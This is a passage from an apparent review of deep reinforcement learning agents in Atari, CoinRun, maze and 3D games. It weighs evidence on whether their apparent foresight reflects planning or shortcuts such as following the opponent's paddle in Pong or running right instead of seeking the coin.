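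This result doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at tunnels, because Atrey and colleagues measured saliency, not where the ball went. Nothing in the network's design requires it to treat mirror images alike, so it can reach the same decision through different computations on the left and right of the screen. The agent might therefore aim at tunnels on both sides even if the saliency maps looked quite different.

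### Amidar: when saliency and behaviour come apart

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. In the agent that Atrey and colleagues trained, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. They tried four changes to the displayed number:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
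- replacing it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They averaged 50 samples of each over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards, usually because it died early. So the agent's play depended on the score, even though the score has no bearing on where the enemies are, as we'd expect of a shortcut cue. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. With object saliency, which masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four correlations, so there was a relationship, but it was far too weak to infer the agent's behaviour from the saliency map.

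Atrey and colleagues' other Amidar study tested an impression people had from watching videos of the agent, that enemies become more salient as they approach. This would suggest that the agent identifies nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When they moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04 and the smallest p-value was 0.47, so the intervention gave no evidence of the pattern.

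Tosch and colleagues tested avoidance in Amidar by changing how the enemies move. During training, the enemies follow fixed loops. The researchers replaced them with enemies that turned at random, chased the player on sight, or followed another simple movement rule. The agent seemed to cope at first, even when the enemies started close by, but it was relying on a button that lets the player jump past them. With jumping disabled, it did about as well as before against the familiar loops but died quickly against everything else. It had apparently memorised the enemies' paths. In ordinary games, this would look just like anticipating where the enemies were about to go.

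### What the tunnel tests leave open

The tunnel test used PPO, and the saliency study used A2C, a close relative of the A3C behind the "tunneling mode", so none of the tested agents was a DQN. Different algorithms, or different runs of one algorithm, may produce agents that treat tunnels differently. The two PPO agents favoured different parts of the wall, and neither aimed at tunnels everywhere. If we treat them as two independent runs of one procedure, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would produce an agent that aims at tunnels everywhere is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

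Tosch's dissertation adds some indirect evidence from ten PPO agents. She built a program that changes one game variable at a time to find changes that alter what an agent does, such as which way it aims. She ran 30 searches for each agent, or 300 in total, and 195 of them ran out of time after 12 hours. Another 21 found explanations that recurred, all involving the paddle's position or the ball's position or velocity. Forty-three found explanations that did not recur, and 42 of those involved the bricks. This fits the idea that the agents paid little attention to the wall. But a change to one brick is much smaller than a new tunnel, and most of the searches never finished.

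The tunnel test also lacks a baseline, because neither Tosch and colleagues nor Atrey and colleagues compare brick-clearing times with those of a random policy. A random policy would lose the ball too soon to be much use, so a better comparison would be a player that returns every ball without aiming. Even that player would clear some bricks faster than others because of the geometry of the bounces. Another useful baseline would be the time the same agent takes to hit the same brick when the rest of the column is intact. If clearing a column at the edge cut that time from 400 steps to 200, the agent would be responding to the tunnel there, even if it was still faster in the centre.

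The agent's habitual opening shot could alone explain the fast result for the central column. Every trial began with a launch, and the researchers noticed that the agent typically returned the launched ball straight up.

These results don't contradict the original description of DQN. An agent that can dig only one tunnel does dig a tunnel, and training may well have strengthened the habit because of the points that followed. But the PPO agents did not show a general ability to use tunnels, which we would expect if their strategy were far-sighted.

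### A more decisive experiment

Tosch's dissertation repeats the tunnel results for the same two agents, and no later published experiment seems to have measured where an agent sends the ball when its tunnel moves. Such a test is practical with Toybox.

The test should start with agents known to tunnel, since asking why an agent does something it rarely does is of little use. Researchers could train at least ten agents with each algorithm, including DQN, and count tunnels on ordinary boards before testing edited ones. Software can help with the counting. The review *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* describes DQNViz, a tool that identified and labelled behaviours such as "digging" and "bouncing" in Breakout agents.

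Next, the researchers would restore one moment of play, with the ball coming down in the same place at the same speed, on three boards. One has an unfinished tunnel on the left, and another has it on the right. The third has the same number of bricks missing, scattered so that they form no tunnel. The researchers would measure where the agent's next shot hits the wall. Since only the bricks differ, a consistent difference in the shots must come from the bricks. Repeating the test with the ball and paddle mirrored would show whether the agent simply aims better on one side.

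Two scripted players would make the results easier to interpret. Tosch wrote both kinds for her search program. One follows the ball and only keeps it in play. The other, called Target, tries to hit the column with the fewest bricks left. If Target couldn't reach a tunnel at the edge either, the test would be too hard for failure to count against any agent.

Target also shows why passing the test would not prove foresight. It would aim for a nearly finished tunnel wherever the researchers put it, but its rule depends only on the number of bricks in a column, not on what happens to a ball that gets behind the wall. A trained network could have a similar rule. Nikulin and colleagues (2019), in one of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, suggested that their agent had no concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

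Another board could distinguish such a rule from foresight. It would have a finished tunnel on the left and bricks only on the right, so sending the ball through the tunnel would earn little or nothing.

| Explanation | Unfinished tunnel moves from left to right | Finished tunnel on the left, only bricks on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of hitting left | Shots stay on the left | Shots go left |
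| Rule of aiming at gaps | Shots move right | Shots go left, through the gap |
| Foresight of the points behind the wall | Shots move right | Shots go right, to the bricks |

Even the last column leaves another explanation open. Good agents often reach the end of a level, when few bricks remain, and they may have learned a separate habit for that situation. To rule this out, the experimenters would need to test arrangements that seldom occur in training and check that the agent still returns the ball normally.

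## Simplified games and hidden cues: does the skill survive a small change?

An agent can score well in an Atari game without looking at the screen. The original console had no source of random numbers, and neither did the emulator that researchers used for years. A given game always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent that happened to play a good game could therefore repeat it from a fixed list of actions.

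*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which stores everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's scores, but DQN beat it in the other three games tested.

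Researchers first dealt with this by varying the start. In some tests the agent does nothing for a random number of moves, and in others it takes over from a random point in a human player's game. A single fixed list of moves fails under either method, but the game is still predictable after the start. If there are up to 30 idle moves, a program needs only 31 lists and a way to tell which one applies. Programs like the Brute still do well under both methods, and in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, idle moves have no effect. Human starts do test the agent in a wider range of situations.

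Machado and colleagues instead proposed "sticky actions", the random repeats of the previous action that Atari researchers now often use:

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς

Here a_t is the action the agent chooses, A_t is the one the game carries out, and ς is usually 0.25. The game will carry out a list with 20 changes of action exactly as written only about 0.3% of the time (0.75^20). An agent that watches the screen can correct the error at the next step. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's hardly changed.

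Both programs also trained with sticky actions in this comparison, so it shows that DQN can learn to play an unpredictable game, but not whether a DQN agent trained in the predictable version had memorised its moves. Sticky actions also don't stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue on the screen.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that trained Pong agents were following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. Because such agents reliably get their paddle to where the ball arrives, they seem to be tracking the ball or even anticipating its path.

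The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. An agent that keeps level with the opponent will therefore usually be level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be easier to follow.

The researchers noticed the shortcut in an agent they had designed to be readable. It receives the positions of the objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then tested ordinary agents, which had learned from pixels, against an opponent that was invisible but still playing. The PPO and DQN agents both dropped to about the level of random play.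 The PPO agents had trained with sticky actions, but this had not prevented the problem.

To test whether the altered game was simply too hard, Delfosse and colleagues retrained their readable agent without any information about the opponent's position. It won ordinary games by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the earlier version, and could also play against the invisible opponent. So a player doesn't need to see the opponent to win.

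Saliency maps had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we'd expect from a sensible player. As in Breakout, the maps showed which pixels mattered but not why. A good player might watch the opponent's paddle to aim past it, so a bright patch there doesn't show that the agent is using a shortcut. Nor does a bright patch on the ball show that the agent uses the ball's height to position its own paddle. In ordinary frames the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always level, so those frames can't reveal which one the agent would follow if their heights differed.

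### Changing many games at once

An overlapping group of researchers later asked how common such failures are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, from 2025, introduces HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on at least 33 Atari games. The team couldn't edit the games' source code, so their software overwrites the console's memory during play. In one Pong variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The software reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to tell which way it is moving, then resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

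The main experiment used 17 games and 32 variations, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The team tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels: DQN, three methods based on it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, and it used a more complex network here. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and had not trained on the variations.

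The study is inconsistent about its seeds. The appendix gives ten episodes for each of three seeds, or 30 in total, but a figure caption describes three trained agents with 30 evaluations each. Elsewhere the researchers refer to "evaluation seeds", which would vary only the test games. If so, some of the results may come from a single trained agent.

To compare agents with people, the team measured how much each player's score changed relative to random play:

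change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

M is the player's score and R is the score from random play, each measured in the new and old versions of the game. A change of −100% means the player has lost its whole advantage over random play. In Pong, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 when the opponent stood still. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so the change is about −86%.

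The human comparison covered 15 games, with one variation of each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The correct figure is probably 128, or only eight or nine people per game, because according to the appendix 160 people took part and 128 remained after exclusions.

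People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more, and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the agents lost most of their advantage in most of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half of its advantage in 10 of the 15. Here are some of the scores, with the original game first in each cell:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
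|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
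| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

### The exceptions

IMPALA's performance barely dropped when the Pong opponent stood still, so agents don't always rely on the paddle shortcut. It also performed well in the modified versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, and its Asterix score rose from about 3,500 to 240,000 when the player had a different character. Random play also scores about nine times as much in that version of Asterix, but this explains only part of the rise. On average across all the variations, IMPALA still did better than an expert human does in the original games.

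Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist are poor evidence that agents fail at easier games, because people did worse too. The change to Ms. Pac-Man was a new maze, which doesn't simplify the game. The researchers suggest that people may have been tired after playing a stressful game, or may have learned a safe route that no longer worked. The agents lost a much larger share of their advantage, but DQN and IMPALA still scored about as much in the new maze as people did. In Bank Heist, the extra police cars chase the player constantly, although each robbery also earns more. People's scores fell only slightly, while every pixel agent scored zero.

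A simpler explanation than confusion for the zeros in Kangaroo is that the agents never learned to climb. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but she can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to learn this, so removing the monkeys removes their source of points. Their failure shows that training didn't teach them to rescue the joey, but not whether they looked ahead when they fought the monkeys.

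Agents that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels generally performed better after the changes. Most colour changes had little effect on them, and the readable agents from the Pong study lost less than 30% of their advantage in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to the rules or the behaviour of other characters still caused large losses, and none of the object-centred agents scored in the Kangaroo variation.

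### Unfamiliar pictures or missing skill?

The main objection to all these tests, as to the edited Breakout boards, is that a network may fail because it can't make sense of the new picture. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. A chess master who couldn't tell the pieces apart would play terribly, but we wouldn't conclude that the master had never been able to plan.

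The HackAtari researchers reply that people handle most of these changes easily. This is a good answer to the objection that the altered games are harder. If beginners do better when the cars stop, a player who understands the road should be able to cross it. But a change that is easy for people can still be large for a network, which is a separate objection. People have seen the same objects in different colours all their lives, while an agent that has only controlled a boxer of one colour has had no reason to learn that colour doesn't matter.

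The human comparison is also less even than it looks:

- Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A control group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much.
- The researchers' example of an instruction page, for Freeway, tells the participant that all the cars have stopped. The agents had no such explanation.
- The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while many of the agents were close to the maximum score. In Pong, people "improved" by about 55% on the study's measure but still lost by 12 points on average. DQN's collapse left it at −15, which is where the people had started.

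Boxing shows why the objection matters. When the boxer turned red, the PPO agent that learned from pixels fell from 99 points to −1. Another PPO agent, which saw the objects only as plain silhouettes, scored about 96 in both versions. The pixel agent had probably lost track of its boxer, so its failure is weak evidence of how it chose its punches. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. The researchers say that people often don't notice such a small shift. The agent may have been using the shields as landmarks for its movements, or the shift may have disturbed its vision in some less meaningful way. We can't tell which from the score.

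The evidence from Pong is stronger. When the opponent stands still, every object looks as it did in training, and only the relation between the opponent and the ball has changed. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle as a shortcut should collapse in this situation. The readable agent's decision tree is independent evidence of the same shortcut. That agent works from object positions, so unfamiliar pixels can't explain its use of the opponent's paddle. The two kinds of PPO agent that saw simplified pictures of the objects still beat the motionless opponent by about 12 points, perhaps because the ball was easier for them to see and they needed the shortcut less.

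A better test of the pixel agents would record the position of the agent's paddle as well as its score. Researchers could hold the opponent's paddle at a different height in each trial while the ball follows the same path. If the agent uses the shortcut, its paddle should move to the opponent's height each time. If the change has merely confused the agent, there is no reason to expect that pattern.

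Freeway is another reason not to draw broad conclusions from a single failure. C51 and M-DQN scored almost nothing when the cars stopped in one arrangement, but did better than in the original game when the cars stopped at the edge. IMPALA, by contrast, made 35 crossings in the first arrangement and 11 in the second. These results fit neither the claim that the agent can't handle stationary cars nor the claim that it understands traffic.

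A failure on an altered game therefore counts against a claim of general skill, but it refutes foresight in the original game only if we can rule out a problem with vision. The networks tested had also each learned a single Atari game. Today's general-purpose models train on far more varied material, so we would need separate tests to know whether they fail in the same way.

### Different algorithms depend on different features

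One way to address the objection is to make two equally unfamiliar changes, only one of which affects a feature the agent seems to use. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in Breakout in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and its variant QR-DQN), using the same network architecture throughout. For each agent, they added up the saliency of the pixels belonging to each object, averaged this over a set of frames, and tracked the result throughout training.

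Early in training, the agents' attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle under all the algorithms. Later, the bricks came to account for about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

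So whether unfamiliar pixels disrupt these agents depends on whether the agent uses the part of the picture that changes. The saliency maps were informative here only because Beylier and colleagues used them to make a prediction and then tested it.

This is a specific reason to doubt that the results of the Breakout tunnel tests, which used only PPO and A2C agents, carry over to DQN. An agent that hardly depends on the bricks is unlikely to aim at gaps between them, though an agent can depend on the bricks without having foresight.

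The HackAtari results support this picture for PPO but not for DQN. When all the bricks turned red, PPO's score went from 391 to 413 and DQN's from 123 to 144, while i-DQN's fell from 259 to 103. The two studies used different DQN agents and may have changed the colours in different ways. Atari agents also commonly receive the screen in greyscale, so a colour change that looks large to us may be a small change in brightness to the network, and one that looks small to us may be a large one. Repeating the test at several brightness levels, with DQN agents from both sources, would show whether the agents or the colours explain the disagreement.

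## Held-out layouts: skill on maps the agent has never seen

Researchers can train an agent on many layouts of one game and test it on new layouts from the same generator. This avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar pictures, because the objects, colours and rules are familiar and only the arrangement is new.

Testing an agent on held-out layouts applies the train/test split, which was routine for image classifiers but still unusual in RL in 2018. The generalisation gap is the agent's average score on its training layouts minus its average score on held-out ones. An agent that has memorised action sequences should have a large gap, because the moves that clear one level will usually fail in another.

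A harder test uses layouts outside the training range, such as mazes larger than any the agent has met. Success on new layouts of the same kind doesn't guarantee success on these. In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent could consult a map and trained on mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells. It then found more than 90% of the targets in larger mazes, up to 21 × 21. The agent in *RL²* (2016) had two attempts at each maze, so it could use what it learned on the first. Its second route matched or beat its first less often in 9 × 9 mazes than in 5 × 5 mazes, the size it trained on.

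### How many levels closed the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure the gap between an agent's performance on its training levels and on unseen ones. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They repeated this five times with fresh training sets and tested each agent over 10,000 episodes. They also used a maze game, RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the cells around it.

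The table gives the percentage of levels solved, on training levels first and held-out levels second:

| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 / 67 | 99 / 67 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 96 / 73 | 98 / 85 | 92 / 68 |
| 4,000 | 90 / 78 | 98 / 96 | 93 / 78 |
| 16,000 | 89 / 88 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 87 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 99 / 98 |
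| Unlimited | 91 / 90 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 |

An agent trained on only 100 levels still solved two thirds of the new ones, so an agent can score fairly well on held-out levels even if it has memorised a lot. A small gap between training and held-out scores can also mislead. The small network's gap closed partly because it got worse at its training levels, so both scores are worth reporting.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, every episode began at the first level of a fixed sequence, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it completed one, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became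 competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

These dated numbers come from small networks that had each learned a single game, and even then larger networks generalised better. But memorised layouts still seem to be a problem for agents trained on one game, as the HackAtari agents' losses in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze suggest.

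Sticky actions cannot replace new levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite a maze study in which sticky actions often failed to prevent memorisation, although in CoinRun, occasional random actions during training improved scores on held-out levels.

### The moved coin

An agent could collect the coin in 98% of new CoinRun levels without seeking it, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these usual levels, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

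Ordinary held-out levels could not have revealed this, however many the researchers used, because "go right" works in all of them. A split between training and test levels exposes only shortcuts that fail on some test levels.

A player that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the result needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents hit the real coin more often than that, so it may have had some effect on their routes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

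Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. Agents that ran to the end could have learned to move right or to move to the wall where the coin usually is. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the network's critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. This mismatch between critic and actor supports the doubt about inferring a "tunneling mode" in Breakout from an agent's critic.

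The same kind of agent can learn to seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The moved coin shows which outcome the agent wasn't pursuing, but not whether it looks ahead. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games bears more directly on foresight. The agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them, so picking up a key looks like preparation for opening a chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.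 It sometimes also tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

An agent that collected keys because it foresaw opening chests would have no reason to collect the extra ones, but a learner like Lind's, which values whatever tends to precede a reward, would value every key.

### Agents that learned to navigate

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) described agents that learned to navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. Whenever an agent reached the goal, it restarted elsewhere in the maze and had to find the goal again. In some mazes the goal moved between episodes, so the agent had to find it each time and then remember where it was.

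The evidence that it did so was mixed. In the smaller maze with a moving goal, the best agent of one type took 14.0 seconds to find the goal the first time and 7.1 seconds on average after that. In the larger maze, the times were 15.4 and 15.0 seconds. Agents of this type averaged 91% of an expert human's score in the smaller maze and 59% in the larger one, but these averages cover only the best five of 64 training runs.

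The walls of the five mazes never moved, so the agents could have learned each layout during training. Mirowski and colleagues partly recognised this problem. They suggested that an agent without memory, which did well in the mazes with fixed goals, might have been reacting to what it saw or following walls. They also expected newly generated mazes to demand more of their agents' memory.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, ran the missing test with a simplified version of the agent. They trained it on up to 1,000 mazes and tested it on 100 others. To measure whether it used what it had learned about a maze, they compared the time it took to find the goal first with the average time it took afterwards:

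ratio = (N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

Here N is the number of times the agent reaches the goal, and τ₁ and τ_N are the steps of its first and last arrivals. If it first reaches the goal at step 300 and then reaches it three more times, the last at step 750, the ratio is 900/450, or 2. A ratio of 1 means finding the goal once didn't help the agent find it again.

When the agent was trained and tested in a single maze with a moving goal, the ratio was generally above 1. On the 100 new mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable use of map information. They also tested the agent on two simple maps, each with two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route in 50.4% of episodes on the first map and 42.6% on the second, no better than chance. On the first map, it set off in whichever direction it was facing.

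Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent on ten of the 1,000 mazes it had trained on, and the ratio was again close to 1. When trained on so many mazes, the agent apparently didn't learn to use a map even in familiar ones, so the problem wasn't only a failure to generalise. A thousand mazes may also have been too few. The RandomMazes agents needed about 64,000, although they had a different view and a different task. The study undermines the inference that an agent has learned to navigate because it finds goals in five mazes, but it doesn't show that a larger network with more training would fail.

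### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other's flag back to its own base. The researchers trained the agents on randomly generated maps and reserved other maps for testing. On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

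The researchers built in an unusually wide range of other controls:

- They compared the agents with random play, scripted bots, 40 human players and versions of the agent with parts removed.
- They tested teams of one to four, although the agents had trained only in pairs, and map sizes that were not in the training set.
- They reduced the agents' accuracy at tagging opponents to roughly the human level. The agents still won more often than humans did.
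- They removed the opponents altogether. The agents captured 37 flags per match in this version, compared with 44 for agents that had trained on it.

They also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. On one fixed, complex held-out map, the testers needed six hours of practice before they could win consistently. The agents moved predictably enough that the testers could draw maps of their preferred routes and coordinate attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

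Some of the agents' tactics look like foresight. For example, agents would wait in the opponents' base for a captured flag to reappear. The researchers used software to count this and other behaviours over 1,000 episodes per agent, which showed that the agents used the tactic repeatedly. But the indoor maps always have a red base and a blue base, so the rule "wait in the room of the other team's colour" would work on every held-out map, just as "go right" works in CoinRun. The preprint includes no test that distinguishes following this rule from expecting the flag, such as making the flag reappear in a room of another colour.

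It also doesn't describe an independent repeat of the whole training run. The 30 agents don't count as 30 independent seeds, because weaker agents periodically copied the networks of stronger ones.

Jaderberg and colleagues found that a simple classifier could answer many questions about the game from the agent's internal state, including some about the near future, such as whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base. This information need not be a prediction that the agent acts on. An agent already running towards a base will soon be there, so its current direction may be enough to answer the question.

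### XLand and AdA: experiments or fiddling?

DeepMind's XLand project varied the task as well as the map. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated 3D worlds with goals such as putting a black cube near a purple one. Their test set had 11,746 tasks, and they designed another 42 by hand. The final agent earned some reward in every solvable test task, though a single rewarded moment was enough to count.

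Stooke and colleagues described the agent as experimenting and using simple tools. In one episode, the goal was on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. In another episode, it rearranged three cubes for most of a minute until they happened to meet the goal, then stopped. The agent never sees its reward, so it must have recognised the solution from what was on the screen.

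An agent could recognise a solution without having foreseen it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent might throw things as a general habit when it is stuck. To test this, researchers could count the ramps it makes over many episodes and compare the rate with that of a scripted player that throws slabs at random but climbs any ramp that results. If the trained agent made ramps much faster, random throwing would be a poor explanation.

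In one failure, the agent fell into a chasm between it and its goal and got stuck, instead of first building a ramp across. An agent that foresaw the fall would have avoided it. But training had never included a place with no way out, so this agent had no chance to learn that such places exist.

In another test, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through 500 episodes, and the agent did almost as well as if it had started with the new goal. This rules out a fixed plan that the agent commits to at the start, but not a reactive rule that takes the goal as an input, as the agent's network does.

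*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) makes a stronger claim for the successor, AdA, crediting it with "hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA's tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, both might vanish and a new object appear. The agent gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, while its network stays fixed. On held-out tasks it improved within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

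AdA must be using what it observes during the test, because it can't know a new task's hidden rules beforehand. Success on a new map can't show this. But an agent could also improve by trying untried combinations and repeating whatever came before a reward. An agent that tests hypotheses should skip an untried combination when earlier results have ruled it out. AdA also isn't model-free. Its training included predicting rewards up to four steps ahead, so any foresight it has would be poor evidence about agents like DQN.

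| Case | Held-out test by the original authors | Other controls they ran | Evidence that would help to establish foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | None: the same five mazes throughout | Agents without memory; an expert human's scores | Efficient routes in unseen mazes, which Dhiman and colleagues looked for and did not find |
| Capture the Flag | New maps, other map sizes and team sizes | Random play, bots, humans, reduced accuracy, professional testers | Repeated training runs; flags that reappear in unexpected rooms |
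| XLand | New worlds and games; 42 hand-designed tasks | Random actions; goals that change mid-episode | Rates of ramp-building compared with random throwing |
| AdA | New tasks with hidden rules | Comparison with humans; different kinds of memory | Skipping untried combinations that earlier results rule out |

### A rule that works in every maze

An agent can solve every held-out maze of a certain kind without a map or any foresight. The generator behind RandomMazes uses Kruskal's algorithm, which connects rooms without ever creating a loop. A maze with *n* rooms therefore has exactly *n* − 1 openings between them, and all its walls join up. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall will go through each opening at most twice, once in each direction, before it returns to where it started. It must reach the goal within

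2(n − 1)

crossings, or 198 in a maze of 100 rooms. It needs to know only where the nearest walls are and which way it last moved. Its generalisation gap would be zero.

Success on new layouts therefore rules out a memorised map but not a general reactive rule. The same limit applies to held-out Sokoban puzzles and to the randomised rooms in hide-and-seek.

The agent's choice of route can be more informative than its success rate. Suppose an agent has explored a short and a long route to the goal in a maze it never trained in, and then starts from a new place. An agent that plans should usually take the shorter route, while a wall-follower will take whichever route its rule leads to. The agent can't have cached a value for each turn during training, because the maze was not part of it. Dhiman and colleagues' two-route maps came close to this test, and their agent seemed to choose between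 the routes at random.

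## Random, untrained and novelty-seeking baselines

Dhiman and colleagues could tell that their agent chose between two routes no better than chance, because a random choice would pick each route half the time. Researchers can't calculate how often chance would produce a tunnel in Breakout or a ramp in XLand, so they have to run an agent that has no information about the goal and count how often it does the same thing.

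### Four baselines

The simplest baseline picks uniformly at random from the available actions at every step, whatever is on the screen. Researchers use it to test whether chance alone would produce the behaviour. The result depends on how they define the set of actions. In a game that lets the player click anywhere on a 64 × 64 grid, for example, a random agent spreads its clicks over 4,096 cells, most of which may be empty background.

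An untrained network has the trained agent's architecture but random starting weights. This baseline tests whether the architecture produces the behaviour before any learning. The same screen always produces the same action probabilities, so the network doesn't behave like an agent that picks actions at random. One untrained Breakout network might hold the paddle against the left wall, while another might move it whenever the ball crosses the middle. Researchers therefore need to try many sets of starting weights, just as they need many seeds. For reasoning models, the nearest equivalent is the base language model before RL, though that model has already learned a great deal from text.

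Random search looks for good weights without working out which action earned which reward. The crudest version draws thousands of sets of weights, runs each for a few episodes and keeps the best. Other versions make small random changes to the current weights θ and move towards the changes that score better:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ [R(θ + νδ_i) − R(θ − νδ_i)] δ_i

Here δ_i is a random direction, ν is the size of the change, R is the total reward from a whole episode, N is the number of directions tried and α sets the step size. If random search finds the behaviour in a network without memory, a fixed response to the current observation can produce it, and training didn't need to estimate any action's later consequences.

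A novelty-seeking agent learns by ordinary RL, but its only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers measure unfamiliarity in several ways:

- With visit counts, the agent earns a bonus such as β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times it has been in state s and β sets the size of the bonus.
- With prediction error, a second network predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse.
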